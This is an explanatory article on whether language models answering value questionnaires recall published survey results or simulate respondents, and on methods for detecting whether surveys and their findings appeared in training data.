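# Recall or simulation: do language models answer value surveys from published findings?

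## What is the difference between recalling a finding and simulating a respondent?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. For some years, researchers have given these models questionnaires that psychologists and sociologists wrote for people. A value test is a questionnaire about values, attitudes or personality that a model answers either as itself or in the role of a described person. The answers are often close to those reported in surveys of real groups. The model may simulate the respondent by deriving an answer from the described person's circumstances, or it may recall the survey's results from its training text. The two look alike when a question has a published answer. But researchers often want to use a model for questions that nobody has yet put to people, and those have no published answer to recall.

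### Three questionnaires and where their results appear

Many of these studies take their questions from the World Values Survey, including nine of the 25 earlier studies listed in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026). The survey began in 1981 and, by its own count, covers almost 120 societies. In each, interviewers ask a representative sample a standard set of questions about religion, democracy, immigration, work, family and many other topics. The seventh wave had 259 core questions and ran in 66 countries, according to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024).

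One of the World Values Survey's best-known questions asks whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one has to be very careful with them. A map in Our World in Data's *Trust* shows that more than 60% of respondents in Norway and Sweden choose trust, compared with fewer than 10% in Colombia, Brazil and Peru. Some public web pages cover just this question in a single country. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a page in an international catalogue of household surveys, reports that 1,028 of 2,596 American respondents, or 39.6%, chose trust. The matching page for Cyprus, IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), puts the share at 7.7%. The raw data are free, and more than 4,000 publications draw on the project, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page. Any large crawl of the web is therefore likely to include the main results many times.

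Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, reduced national culture to a handful of scores. He began with a survey of employees of one company, IBM, and in 1980 published country scores for dimensions such as individualism (how far people look after only themselves and their immediate families) and power distance (how far people expect and accept unequal power). There are now six dimensions, and the current questionnaire, the VSM 2013, has four questions for each. For power distance it asks how important it is to have a boss one can respect (item 2) and to have a boss who consults one (item 7), how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss (item 20), and whether organizations should avoid giving people two bosses (item 23). If m stands for a country's mean answer to an item, the country's score is, up to a constant:

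35 × (m7 − m2) + 25 × (m20 − m23)

Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* offers the official country scores as a free download, and thousands of publications cite his work every year.

People who fill in the current questionnaire do not reproduce those scores. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, analyzed the answers of 22,863 people in 57 countries to three of the six scales. The resulting country scores correlated with the official ones at 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence. Most of the participants were students, so a representative sample might come closer. Still, a model that answers the VSM 2013 as a Swede or a Malaysian and matches the official score has done something these respondents did not. Its answers most likely came from the score table or one of the many texts that repeat it.

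Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures values indirectly, by describing people and asking respondents how much each one is like them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives the example "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", which measures conformity. The questionnaire has a 40-item form and a 21-item form, and the European Social Survey has included the shorter one in every round since 2002. Two or three items measure each of ten values. To compare people, researchers subtract each respondent's average over all 21 items, because some people rate everything high. The German social science institute GESIS prints all 21 items on one page with the scoring key and the average answers. On a six-point scale, the portrait of someone who wants to be rich averages 2.70 in Germany and 3.10 across 29 countries. A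 training set that included this page would contain the questions, the scoring key and the results together.

### How a model fills in a questionnaire

A typical prompt describes a person, states the question and lists the permitted answers with their numbers. The description, called the persona prompt, may be a single country name or several paragraphs of biography. Researchers who want the model's own answer leave it out.

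The model then assigns a probability to every possible next word. Researchers can read the probabilities of the listed answers directly, or take the most likely word at each step, which is called greedy decoding. They can also sample answers at random according to the probabilities, repeating the question dozens or hundreds of times to get a spread of answers they can compare with the spread in a human sample. Some researchers have the model write out its reasons before it picks a number. Others don't ask for a number at all. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that collects a free-text reply and places it on the scale by its similarity to reference statements. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, that method matched people's ranking of the products at about 90% of the reliability that people reach when they answer twice.

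These choices can decide the result. Libovický asked four small open models 143 questions from the World Values Survey, rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, and averaged the squared differences between each model's answers and a country's means. By this measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. One model, Mistral, came within 0.022 of the Americans when he prompted it to give reasons first and sampled its answers repeatedly. With the same prompt and greedy decoding, the distance was 0.188. So depending on the decoding method, the same model looked either like a population from a neighboring Western country or further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians. Larger and newer models may vary less, but anyone using them still has to make the same choices.

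*GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (Ong, 2024) separates two reasons for giving models value tests, which are to learn about the model and to learn about people. The same output can serve either purpose. Tao and colleagues, whose work Ong reviews, gave GPT models survey questions to find out which cultures the models lean toward, and concluded that the answers resembled those of Western, Protestant countries. Such a result describes the model under one particular prompt, and *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) warns against reading it as a fixed trait, since a different prompt can produce a different personality. When researchers want to learn about people, they use the model as a synthetic respondent. They have it answer a survey as a described person would, and treat its answer as a stand-in for that person's.

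Recall causes a different problem in each case. A model that recognizes a questionnaire may give the answer that its training text associates with the test, which is weak evidence of how it will advise a user on a related matter. With a synthetic respondent, the recalled figure may be correct, which makes the recall hard to notice.

### Silicon sampling

The practice of building a whole survey sample out of synthetic respondents has the name silicon sampling. It comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, who worked with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had released in 2020. They started from a difficulty. A model learns from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any country. Their remedy was to take the mix of people from a real survey and rely on the model only for the answers. If V is a vote and B a person's background,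 then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. The American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, supplied P(B), the share of each background. GPT-3 supplied P(V | B). For every real respondent the researchers wrote a short first-person backstory, covering race, gender, age, ideology, party and the like, and had the model complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for...".

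GPT-3's average Republican vote share was close to the survey's for 2012 (39.1% against 40.4%) and 2016 (43.2% against 47.7%). The 2020 election was a harder test because GPT-3's training data ended in 2019. The model's share for Donald Trump was 47.2%, against 41.2% in the survey, the largest error of the three elections. Yet the correlation between the model's votes and those of the matching respondents was 0.94, slightly higher than for the earlier elections.

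Argyle and colleagues took results like these as evidence of "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that the relations between ideas, attitudes and backgrounds in the model mirror those in human groups. The vote data may also have a simpler explanation. The backstories stated each person's party and ideology, and a model could predict most votes from these if it had learned how Republicans and Democrats vote. For 2020, the model's vote matched the respondent's in 97% of cases among strong partisans. Among pure independents, the match was 53%, barely better than chance, because their party label doesn't indicate how they vote.

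In another of their studies, the model received a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and predicted the twelfth. Pairs of answers were about as strongly associated as in the human data. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) later repeated this analysis under different settings and found that the correlation between human and simulated associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a quick and a slow way of producing silicon samples with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and both kinds of sample still diverged meaningfully from the human ones.

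### Four routes to the same answer

Suppose a researcher asks a model to answer the trust question 100 times as a Norwegian and 100 times as a Colombian. The model could arrive at its answers in four ways.

In finding recall, the model answers from a published result about the group. For example, its training text contained the share of Norwegians who trust most people, and it picks "can be trusted" at about that rate.

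Group association is a general belief about a group, learned from ordinary text rather than from a particular study. News reports and travel writing portray Norway as orderly and honest, and often mention Colombia together with crime and armed conflict. Norway is also richer and more equal than Colombia, and Our World in Data shows that richer and more equal countries tend to report more trust. A model could therefore predict that Norwegians report more trust than Colombians even if its training data contained no trace of the survey.

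Simulation means deriving the answer from the described person's circumstances, which can also be done for questions with no published answer. A persona prompt might describe a nurse in Bergen who once lost her wallet and got it back with the money inside, or a street vendor in Bogotá who has been robbed twice. The model works out what each would probably say, and the national average comes from the answers of many such people.

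Last, the model may give its default answer, the one it would have given with no persona at all. The description has no effect.

Invented figures show how hard it is to tell these apart from averages. The survey row only resembles the published results.

| Share answering "most people can be trusted" (illustrative) | Norway | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of real people | 65% | 5% |
| Finding recall | 64% | 6% |
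| Group association | 80% | 15% |
| Simulation | 58% | 14% |
| Default answer | 40% | 40% |

Recall, association and simulation all put Norway far above Colombia, so all three would count as successes in a study that reported only the correlation across countries. Closeness to the survey doesn't show that a model is simulating respondents either, since the most accurate numbers in the example come from the model that did no simulating. The default answer is wrong for both countries but can still look accurate when they are pooled. It misses their survey average of 35% by five points, while group association misses by more than twelve. If the researcher had tested only Americans, a default of 40% would have almost exactly matched the real figure of 39.6%.

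To separate the routes, researchers have to change something and watch what happens to the answers. Each route, if it worked alone, would predict a different pattern across five tests:

| Test | Finding recall | Group association | Simulation | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong country label: a Norwegian's life story, labelled Colombian | Falls to Colombia's published figure | Falls to the level of Colombia's reputation | Stays mostly with the life story | No change |
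| Reworded item | Loses accuracy if new words hide the known question; keeps the old answer if a small edit reverses the meaning | Follows the meaning | Follows the meaning | May shift with the wording, by the same amount for both countries |
| New item with no published answer | Has no figure to return; country differences vanish or come from a similar known question | Right where the country's reputation covers the topic, otherwise a guess | About as accurate as on old items | Same answer for both countries |
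| Result after the training cutoff | Repeats the last published figure and misses any change | Repeats the reputation and misses any change | Follows a change if the prompt describes what has changed in people's lives | No change |
| Differences between people within a country | Identical answers, or scatter unrelated to the person | Differences along familiar lines such as age or class, and sameness within each group | Differences that follow each person's circumstances | Only random scatter |

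Some of these tests are weaker than they look. Trust changes slowly in most countries, so a model can score well on a new survey by repeating an old figure, and only the questions on which opinion has changed are informative. Suitable data are coming from the World Values Survey, which planned its eighth wave for 2024 to 2026, and from British fieldwork that *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, announces for 2026. A model with a 2025 training cutoff cannot have read the British results. Rewording a question can expose recall of a finding but cannot distinguish group association from simulation, because both follow the meaning of the question. Using the wrong country label distinguishes them better, though not perfectly, because living in Colombia is itself one of a person's circumstances, and a good simulation's answers should change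 a little when the label does.

The test of differences between people depends on distinguishing aggregate recovery, which is how closely simulated group averages match the real ones, from individual-level recovery, which is how closely simulated answers match those of the particular people described. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) found that the model with the most accurate individual answers does not always best match the overall pattern. Four models answered a European survey on attitudes to AI from the profiles of real respondents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the smallest errors person by person, while other models sometimes came closer to the real spread of answers. Ong traces part of the difficulty to uncertainty about whether a model's output represents a draw from a population of distinct voices or something nearer to a summary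 of what a library holds on the subject. If it is a summary, a hundred runs give one average a hundred times, with some noise, and should not be treated as a hundred people.

### When the routes mix

A model can both simulate a respondent and recall a finding within a single answer. A persona prompt that reads "a 45-year-old woman from Norway" gives it very little to simulate from, so it has to fill in a likely job, income and neighborhood, which it can only draw from training text about Norwegians. It may then adjust its answer toward a remembered survey figure. *It Knew Too Much* reports that models answering the trust question referred to known survey results without being directly prompted to. Checks for contamination, meaning the presence of test questions, scoring rules or results in the training data, can establish that such recall was possible, but not that it produced a given answer.

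Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, argues that a model playing a Midwestern farmer matches patterns, imitating what such a person might say from traces in its training data. On that view every answer is a kind of recall, and the distinction between recall and simulation is illusory. Madden may well be right about the mechanism, but simulation is defined by whether the answers stay accurate on questions with no published result. A model that matches patterns could pass that test if the patterns it had learned were general enough. Madden also accepts that using a model to fill gaps between well-documented cases can be useful within stated limits, provided researchers check the output against human data.

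A good simulation draws on knowledge of the group. Norwegians trust strangers partly because they live among people who do the same, so a simulated Norwegian who lacked that knowledge would be less realistic. The knowledge becomes a problem when it overrides the person's own circumstances, so that the robbed street vendor and a contented Bogotá pensioner give the same reply. It is also a problem when a researcher presents the result as new evidence. If the survey figure is 65% and the silicon sample's is 64%, the agreement may show only that the model's training text included the survey. It would then give no reason to believe the model's figure for a question that has never been surveyed.

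## How can one tell whether a model saw a survey or its results in training?

Most methods for detecting what a model saw in training come from computer scientists who test models on benchmarks, which are public sets of questions with right answers. A model that saw the questions in training scores higher than its ability warrants. Surveys have no right answers, and their publishers release the results along with the questions. The methods therefore work fairly well for detecting whether a model saw a questionnaire's wording, but much less well for detecting whether it saw the results.

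### Searching the training text

The simplest check is to search the training text for the survey. Anyone with enough computing power can do this when the developer has released the text, as a few have. The Pythia family of models, for example, trained on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, Wikipedia articles, academic papers and computer code.

*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) searched the Pile for texts used in studies of reading. In these studies, psychologists measure how long people spend on each word of a passage and test whether they slow down on words to which a language model assigns low probability. Many of the passages are available online, so a model might assign their words high probability only because it was trained on them. The researchers indexed about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from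 the Pile, and another 8.7 billion from an imitation of GPT-2's training data. For each passage, they looked up the longest run of tokens that also occurred in the training text, and how often it occurred.

A short run may turn up by coincidence. If a run has probability p of starting at any given word, the chance that it occurs at least once among n words is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the researchers marked the runs for which this chance was below 5%. Only one of their five collections had passages that occurred in full in both sets of training text, and most of those occurred fewer than ten times.

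The same search would work for the Portrait Values Questionnaire, one item at a time. The coincidence formula matters here because survey questions use everyday language. "Most people can be trusted" is bound to occur in many texts that have nothing to do with surveys, but the full question with both answer options is very unlikely to occur by chance. Unlike every other method, searching also finds the documents themselves, so the researcher can see whether they print the answers beside the questions.

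The main weakness of searching training data for a survey is that the search finds only exact wording. Oh and colleagues point out that their method misses paraphrases, and that comparing texts by meaning would take too much computation at this scale. The search would also miss a translated questionnaire. The companies behind the best-known models rarely disclose their training data, so researchers must infer its contents from how the models behave.

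### Asking the model to finish the question

A model that has memorized a text can often continue it. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tested for this with a method called guided completion. They gave the model the name of a benchmark and the first part of one of its entries, and told it to finish the entry exactly as it appears in the benchmark. For comparison, they repeated the request without naming the benchmark. One entry describes a dog that chases a cat up a tree. When the prompt named the benchmark, GPT-4 continued with "The cat waited at the top", matching the original word for word. Without the name, it wrote a longer, different sentence.

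The researchers drew ten entries from each part of a benchmark and counted that part as contaminated if the model reproduced one entry exactly or two almost exactly. They had GPT-4 judge the matches. Its verdicts agreed with those of two human experts in all 14 cases when GPT-4 was the model being tested, and in 13 of 14 when it was GPT-3.5. But the experts applied the same rule, so this agreement shows that a model can do the grading and is little evidence of what was in the training data. Better evidence comes from another experiment, in which the researchers deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three benchmarks that had seemed clean. Afterwards, the test found exact copies from all three.

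A researcher could test a model on Schwartz's questionnaire by naming it and asking the model to complete "It is important to her never to". If the model writes "annoy anyone", it has very probably seen the item, since so many other endings would fit. The test works only if the missing words are hard to guess. Completing "Most people can be" with "trusted" would not show that the model had seen the item, because "trusted" is an obvious ending. Researchers have also run contamination checks on the standard psychological inventories.

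A model's failure to complete a text is weak evidence that it never saw the text in training. The model may have seen an item only once or twice and be unable to recite it, or it may refuse. Golchin and Surdeanu also tried an older method, prompting a model to produce the first entries of a benchmark. The results for GPT-4 were inconclusive in every case, probably because of filters against reproducing copyrighted text.

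Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, compared several checks in a setting where they knew which questions had leaked. For each of four small open models and two benchmarks, they picked 600 questions that the model had answered wrongly and trained it further on half of them. They then tested how well each check told the two halves apart. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged questions that had leaked with the share of leaked questions that the check flagged. A check that flagged all 600 questions would score 67.

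| Check | Sign of leakage | F1 score | Use on a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half question | Model picks the right answer after seeing only the last seven words | 51–71 | None, since there is no right answer |
| Option order | Original order of the answer options is the most probable one | 78–96 | Poor, since rating scales have a natural order |
| Option completion | Model reproduces the wording of an answer option | 82–100 | Poor for standard options such as "strongly agree", better for the question itself |

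Completion did well and needs no access to a model's probabilities, so it also works on commercial models. The scores are probably higher than they would be after ordinary training, though, because the models went through the leaked questions ten times in a short burst of extra training, whereas developers usually run through their main training text about once.

### Measuring how expected the text is

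Researchers who can read a model's probabilities can try a membership test, which scores a text by how predictable the model finds it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed one called Min-K% Prob. Their idea was that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the training data contains fewer. The test ignores the easy words and averages over the hardest:

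Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁)

p(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. The sum runs over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of these tokens. Shi and colleagues set k to 20.

Suppose the item is "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and each of its nine words is one token. With k at 20, the test uses the two least expected words. A model that has never seen the item might give these two words probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05. Their natural logarithms are −3.91 and −3.00, so the score, which is the average, is −3.45. In a model that has memorized the item, the two lowest probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.5, for a score of −0.80. The researcher flags the item if its score is above a chosen threshold.

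The usual measure of such a test is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 across five models. They used Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as the texts from the training data and pages about events in 2023 as the texts from outside it.

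That comparison was too easy. Duan, Suri and colleagues argued in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that pages about recent events differ from older ones in vocabulary and subject, so a test can tell them apart by date without detecting any memory of the text. They instead compared texts from the part of the Pile used in training with texts from the part held back. For models of up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), none of five membership tests reached an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. On the Pile as a whole, Min-K% Prob scored 0.52 with the largest model.

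Duan and colleagues gave two reasons for the tests' poor results. First, a model retains little trace of a text that it sees about once among hundreds of billions of other words. Second, unseen text overlaps with seen text. About a third of all seven-word sequences in the held-back Wikipedia passages also occurred in the training data. When the researchers changed a small fraction of the tokens in texts that the models had trained on, the tests classed the altered texts as unseen, often with more confidence than they had for texts that really were unseen.

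Later work has improved on this only modestly. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) used a test that takes much more computation because it involves training many additional models for comparison. The test beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% Prob had an average AUC across five open models of 0.56 to 0.62, depending on text length, and 0.53 to 0.58 on paraphrased texts. All these models are small by current standards. Detection tends to get easier as models grow, so the tests might do better on the largest ones if their owners gave access to the probabilities.

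Survey questions are difficult for membership tests, partly because they are short. A nine-word question is far shorter than the 32-token passages that were the shortest Shi and colleagues tried. Survey questions also use plain language so that every respondent can understand them. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to flag unseen text made up of common words, so the method could easily misidentify a newly written survey question as one the model saw in training.

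Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership tests do work on language models when researchers combine the scores of many documents. A rough calculation suggests that combining scores could also work for surveys with enough questions. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations between seen and unseen questions. With 21 survey questions and 21 unseen ones for comparison, the gap would be about 0.6 standard errors, too small to distinguish from noise. With the World Values Survey's 259 core questions and as many new ones, it would be about two standard errors, just enough for conventional statistical significance. The new questions would have to match the old ones closely in style, or the test would again detect the difference in style.

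### Testing for the published order

In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) compared a benchmark's published question order with other orders of the same questions, so they needed no unseen comparison texts. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the benchmark should not systematically assign it a higher probability than the other orders. A model trained on the published file may have learned which question follows which, and would then assign the published order a higher probability.

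For Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire, the researcher writes out all the items in their published order as one text and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens. Then she shuffles the items, adds up the log probabilities again, and repeats this m times. The p-value is

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose a researcher makes 99 shuffles of the questionnaire. The published order has a log probability of −612, and the shuffles range from −655 to −618. No shuffle scores higher than the published order, so p = (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 1/100. If the model had never seen the questionnaire and the order was arbitrary, the published order would score highest in only one test in a hundred. If four shuffles had scored higher, p would be 5/100. With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 1/100 however well the model knows the questionnaire, so stronger evidence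 requires more shuffles.

Oren and colleagues also devised a version without this floor. It cuts the list into blocks of neighboring questions, compares the published order of each block with the average of its shuffles, and uses a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. They tried both versions on a model of 1.4 billion parameters, trained on text containing ten benchmarks that were each planted between 1 and 100 times. Both versions detected every benchmark that appeared at least ten times, for which the block version gave p-values of 2 in 100 billion or less. Neither detected a benchmark that appeared only once. In further trials, reliable detection required about four copies.

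In one study, the test found little sign of contamination in existing public models. But when *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied it to models of about 7 billion parameters, using a set of multilingual benchmarks, all but one showed contamination at the 0.001 significance level. The results may differ because the benchmarks were different, or because the published order of the benchmark items was not arbitrary.

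That problem is serious for surveys. The World Values Survey groups its questions by topic, and any competent model will assign a higher probability to a question about religion when it follows another one. The model would therefore assign the published order a higher probability than a random one even if it had never seen the questionnaire. A researcher could shuffle questions only within a topic, though even there, general questions often come before specific ones. She could also run the test on a model that cannot have read the survey, as Oren and colleagues did with a model trained only on medical literature. If that model also assigns the published order a higher probability, then doing so is not evidence that a model saw the survey. Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire suits the test better because it scatters the items for each value through the list. But it is much shorter than the benchmarks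 of 500 or more questions on which Oren and colleagues showed that the method works, and too short to cut into useful blocks.

A positive result would show that the model had read the questions word for word, in order, but not whether it had also read the answers.

### Asking for a study's numbers

To check whether a model saw a study's results in training, a researcher can ask it what the study found. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, did this for 180 papers published between 2009 and 2018, mostly in psychology, economics and political science. They mainly tested whether a model could redo each paper's analysis from the original data. Since it might instead reproduce the result from its training data, they ran a separate recall check on Claude Opus 4.7. They gave it each paper's reference and the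 claim in question, but no data, and told it not to guess. They asked whether it knew the paper and, if so, for the finding, the direction of the effect, the test statistic and the sample size.

Opus 4.7 identified 14 of the 180 papers as familiar. None of the effects it recalled came within 0.20 of the published value in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

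The main result was that Opus 4.7, when it had the data, came within 0.05 of the published effect in 24% of the studies for which it produced an estimate. It could not state these effects when asked, so it probably was not copying them from memory.

However, the check was demanding, because the model had to remember both the test statistic and the sample size to get Cohen's d right. Suppose a study compared two groups with 100 people in all and reported t = 2.5, which corresponds to a d of about 0.5. A model that recalled the correct t-value but recalled a sample of 400 would get a d of about 0.25 and fail. The instruction not to guess may also have kept the model from reporting vague memories, and the published table does not show how many of the 14 answers included a number.

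A synthetic respondent can look accurate without exact recall, because a model that has learned only that an effect was positive, or that one country scored far above another, can shift its answers in the right direction. Holtdirk and colleagues caution that earlier exposure to a paper could also help a model in ways their check would miss, such as by making the prompt easier to interpret. And a failure to recall the statistics of 180 individual papers is weak evidence about recall of the trust question, whose results appear in encyclopedias, newspapers and textbooks.

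A recall check that finds no memorization is more convincing if the same check detects data the model has almost certainly seen. In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models had memorized three old public chemistry datasets. As a positive control they added atomic masses and boiling points, which any model will have read, and as a negative control they added measurements published after the models' training cutoff. They found no evidence that the models were retrieving exact values from the old datasets. Yet when the largest models were given no examples, their predictions of how well compounds dissolve in water still correlated with the measured values at about 0.85 to 0.90. Evidently a model can predict published numbers accurately without being able to recite them. It may have learned the general relationship between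 a molecule's structure and its solubility, much as it may have learned which countries have more trusting people.

A survey version could use a famous national figure as the positive control and an unpublished one as the negative control. Decimals would help identify recall, because a model that can only estimate American trust to within five points either way has roughly a one in a hundred chance of giving exactly 39.6%. Exact matches for several countries would therefore point strongly to recall. Misses would be harder to interpret, because different survey waves, weights and rounding produce several published figures for the same country.

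### Accuracy and citation counts

An indirect method is to check whether a model's accuracy depends on when a study was published and how often it has been cited. *AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) did this in molecular biology with CRISPR screens, experiments that alter thousands of genes to see which ones affect, for example, a cell's resistance to a drug. For each of 1,920 entries, a model received a description of the experiment and predicted which 100 genes were most likely to matter. The researchers then regressed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the year of publication, the number of citations and the type of experiment. Accuracy was higher for screens with more citations, and this largely explained the apparent effect of the year.

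That is what one would expect if the model was partly remembering results, because many other papers discuss a well-cited experiment. On 19 screens published after September 2025, the language models lost more accuracy than a smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task, but the leading language models still did best. De Brouwer and colleagues concluded, probably rightly, that memorization did not account for all of their advantage.

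A researcher could apply this method to surveys by checking whether a model's simulated averages are closer to the real ones for questions that many publications cite. The method needs no access to the training text or the model's probabilities, and it can detect memories too vague for the model to state. But its results are easy to misread, because well-cited survey results tend to concern large differences between countries, which a model could get right from general knowledge of those countries. The researcher would have to compare questions on which countries differ by similar amounts, and even then a question may be famous because its answers make intuitive sense and so are easy to guess. Comparing survey results from before and after the training cutoff avoids some of these difficulties.

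### Why findings are harder to detect than questions

Survey questions are easier to search for in training data than survey findings, because a question has an official wording. A finding such as "Nordic countries are trusting" may appear as a row in a spreadsheet, a shade on a map, the phrase "six in ten Norwegians", or a travel writer's remark that people leave their bicycles unlocked. Thousands of texts restate it, many without mentioning a survey. Searching for the exact figure works no better, because "39.6%" appears on many pages about other subjects and a journalist would write "four in ten".

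The other methods have the same difficulty. In a guided completion, a model that finishes "The share of Norwegians who trust most people is" with a figure near the real one may have recalled it or estimated it. A membership test needs a particular text to score, and any model with broad training data will assign a relatively high probability to "Norwegians trust each other", whether or not it saw that sentence in training. The order test doesn't apply, because a single finding has no order to shuffle.

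Even complete access to the training data would answer only part of the question. If a developer deleted every trace of the World Values Survey from it, the model could still answer from its associations with the group and give almost the same number.

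## How well do models know the standard questionnaires, and what does that do to tests of their own values?

A questionnaire's wording is easier to trace than its results. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how well 21 models know four widely used questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) has 44 items on personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The PVQ-40 is the 40-item form of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3) covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Researchers have given all four to models to describe the models' own personality or values.

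### Five tasks

In the first task, the model gets only the questionnaire's name and an item number and has to write out the item. Software then rates how similar the answer is in meaning to the original, and identical texts score 1. In the second task, the model has to fill in an item's most important word, which has been removed, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved".

The other three tasks concern scoring. The model has to name the trait that an item measures, state how many points each answer option earns toward that trait, and pick the option that produces a given target score. Reverse-scored items make the last two harder. For example, agreeing with an item about being reserved lowers the extraversion score, so "strongly agree" earns one point instead of five.

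| Task | Measure | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item from its number | Similarity (higher is better) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a definition of the trait |
| Supply the missing word | Share correct | 0.39 | 0.79 | No chance value; 0.16 to 0.41 for models near the bottom, depending on the questionnaire |
| Name the trait | F1 score | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
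| Score the answer options | Average error in points (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale, 1.94 on a six-point scale |
| Reach a target score | Average error in points (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale, 2.17 on a six-point scale |

The chance value for scoring the options follows from a short calculation. Suppose the scale has K points and a model guesses each option's score at random. The true score and the guess then form one of K² equally likely pairs. A gap of d points occurs in 2(K − d) of these pairs, so the average gap is

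(1/K²) × Σ d × 2(K − d) = (K² − 1) / (3K)

where the sum runs from d = 1 to K − 1. On a five-point scale there are 25 pairs. Eight of them differ by one point, six by two, four by three and two by four. That makes 8 + 12 + 12 + 8 = 40 points, and 40/25 = 1.60.

Han and colleagues set the targets in the target task at the lowest, middle and highest scores. On a five-point scale, a random answer misses a target of 1 or 5 by an average of 2 points and a target of 3 by 1.2, which averages to 1.73 across the three targets.

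### How much of this is memory?

Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is strong, especially for the BFI-44 and the PVQ-40. Their numbers support this for some models, but less clearly for the typical model.

When a typical model writes out an item from its number, the result is no closer to the original than a textbook definition of the trait (similarity of 0.31 against 0.32). The models did slightly better than the definitions on the BFI-44 (0.36 against 0.32) and the SD-3 (0.24 against 0.19), and worse on the PVQ-40 (0.37 against 0.41) and the MFQ (0.17 against 0.30). The comparison slightly favors the definitions, because they always describe the right trait, while the model has to identify the trait from the item's number. Still, most models seem to have written something on the general topic.

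GPT-5 did far better on the BFI-44, with a similarity of 0.67. When another model graded the rewritten BFI-44 items from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar), GPT-5 averaged 5.74, while most models got 2 or less. A model can't work out an item's wording from its number, so GPT-5 must have memorized much of this questionnaire. Its grade on the PVQ-40 was only 2.77, though it may know those items without knowing their numbers.

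Some of these averages are unreliable because they leave out refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a similarity of 0.95 on the MFQ, but it refused 97% of the requests, so that figure is based on about three answers.

As with guided completion, supplying a missing word is good evidence of memory only when many words would fit. GPT-5 supplied the right word for 84% of the BFI-44 items, while the average across models was 34%. On the PVQ-40 the average was 57%, and even models near the bottom got 41%. Scores were probably higher there because a PVQ-40 item describes a person in two sentences that often make the same point, so a model can guess the missing word from the rest of the item.

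Naming the trait an item measures doesn't require remembering the questionnaire. Someone who has never seen it can read "is talkative" and a list of the five traits and choose extraversion.

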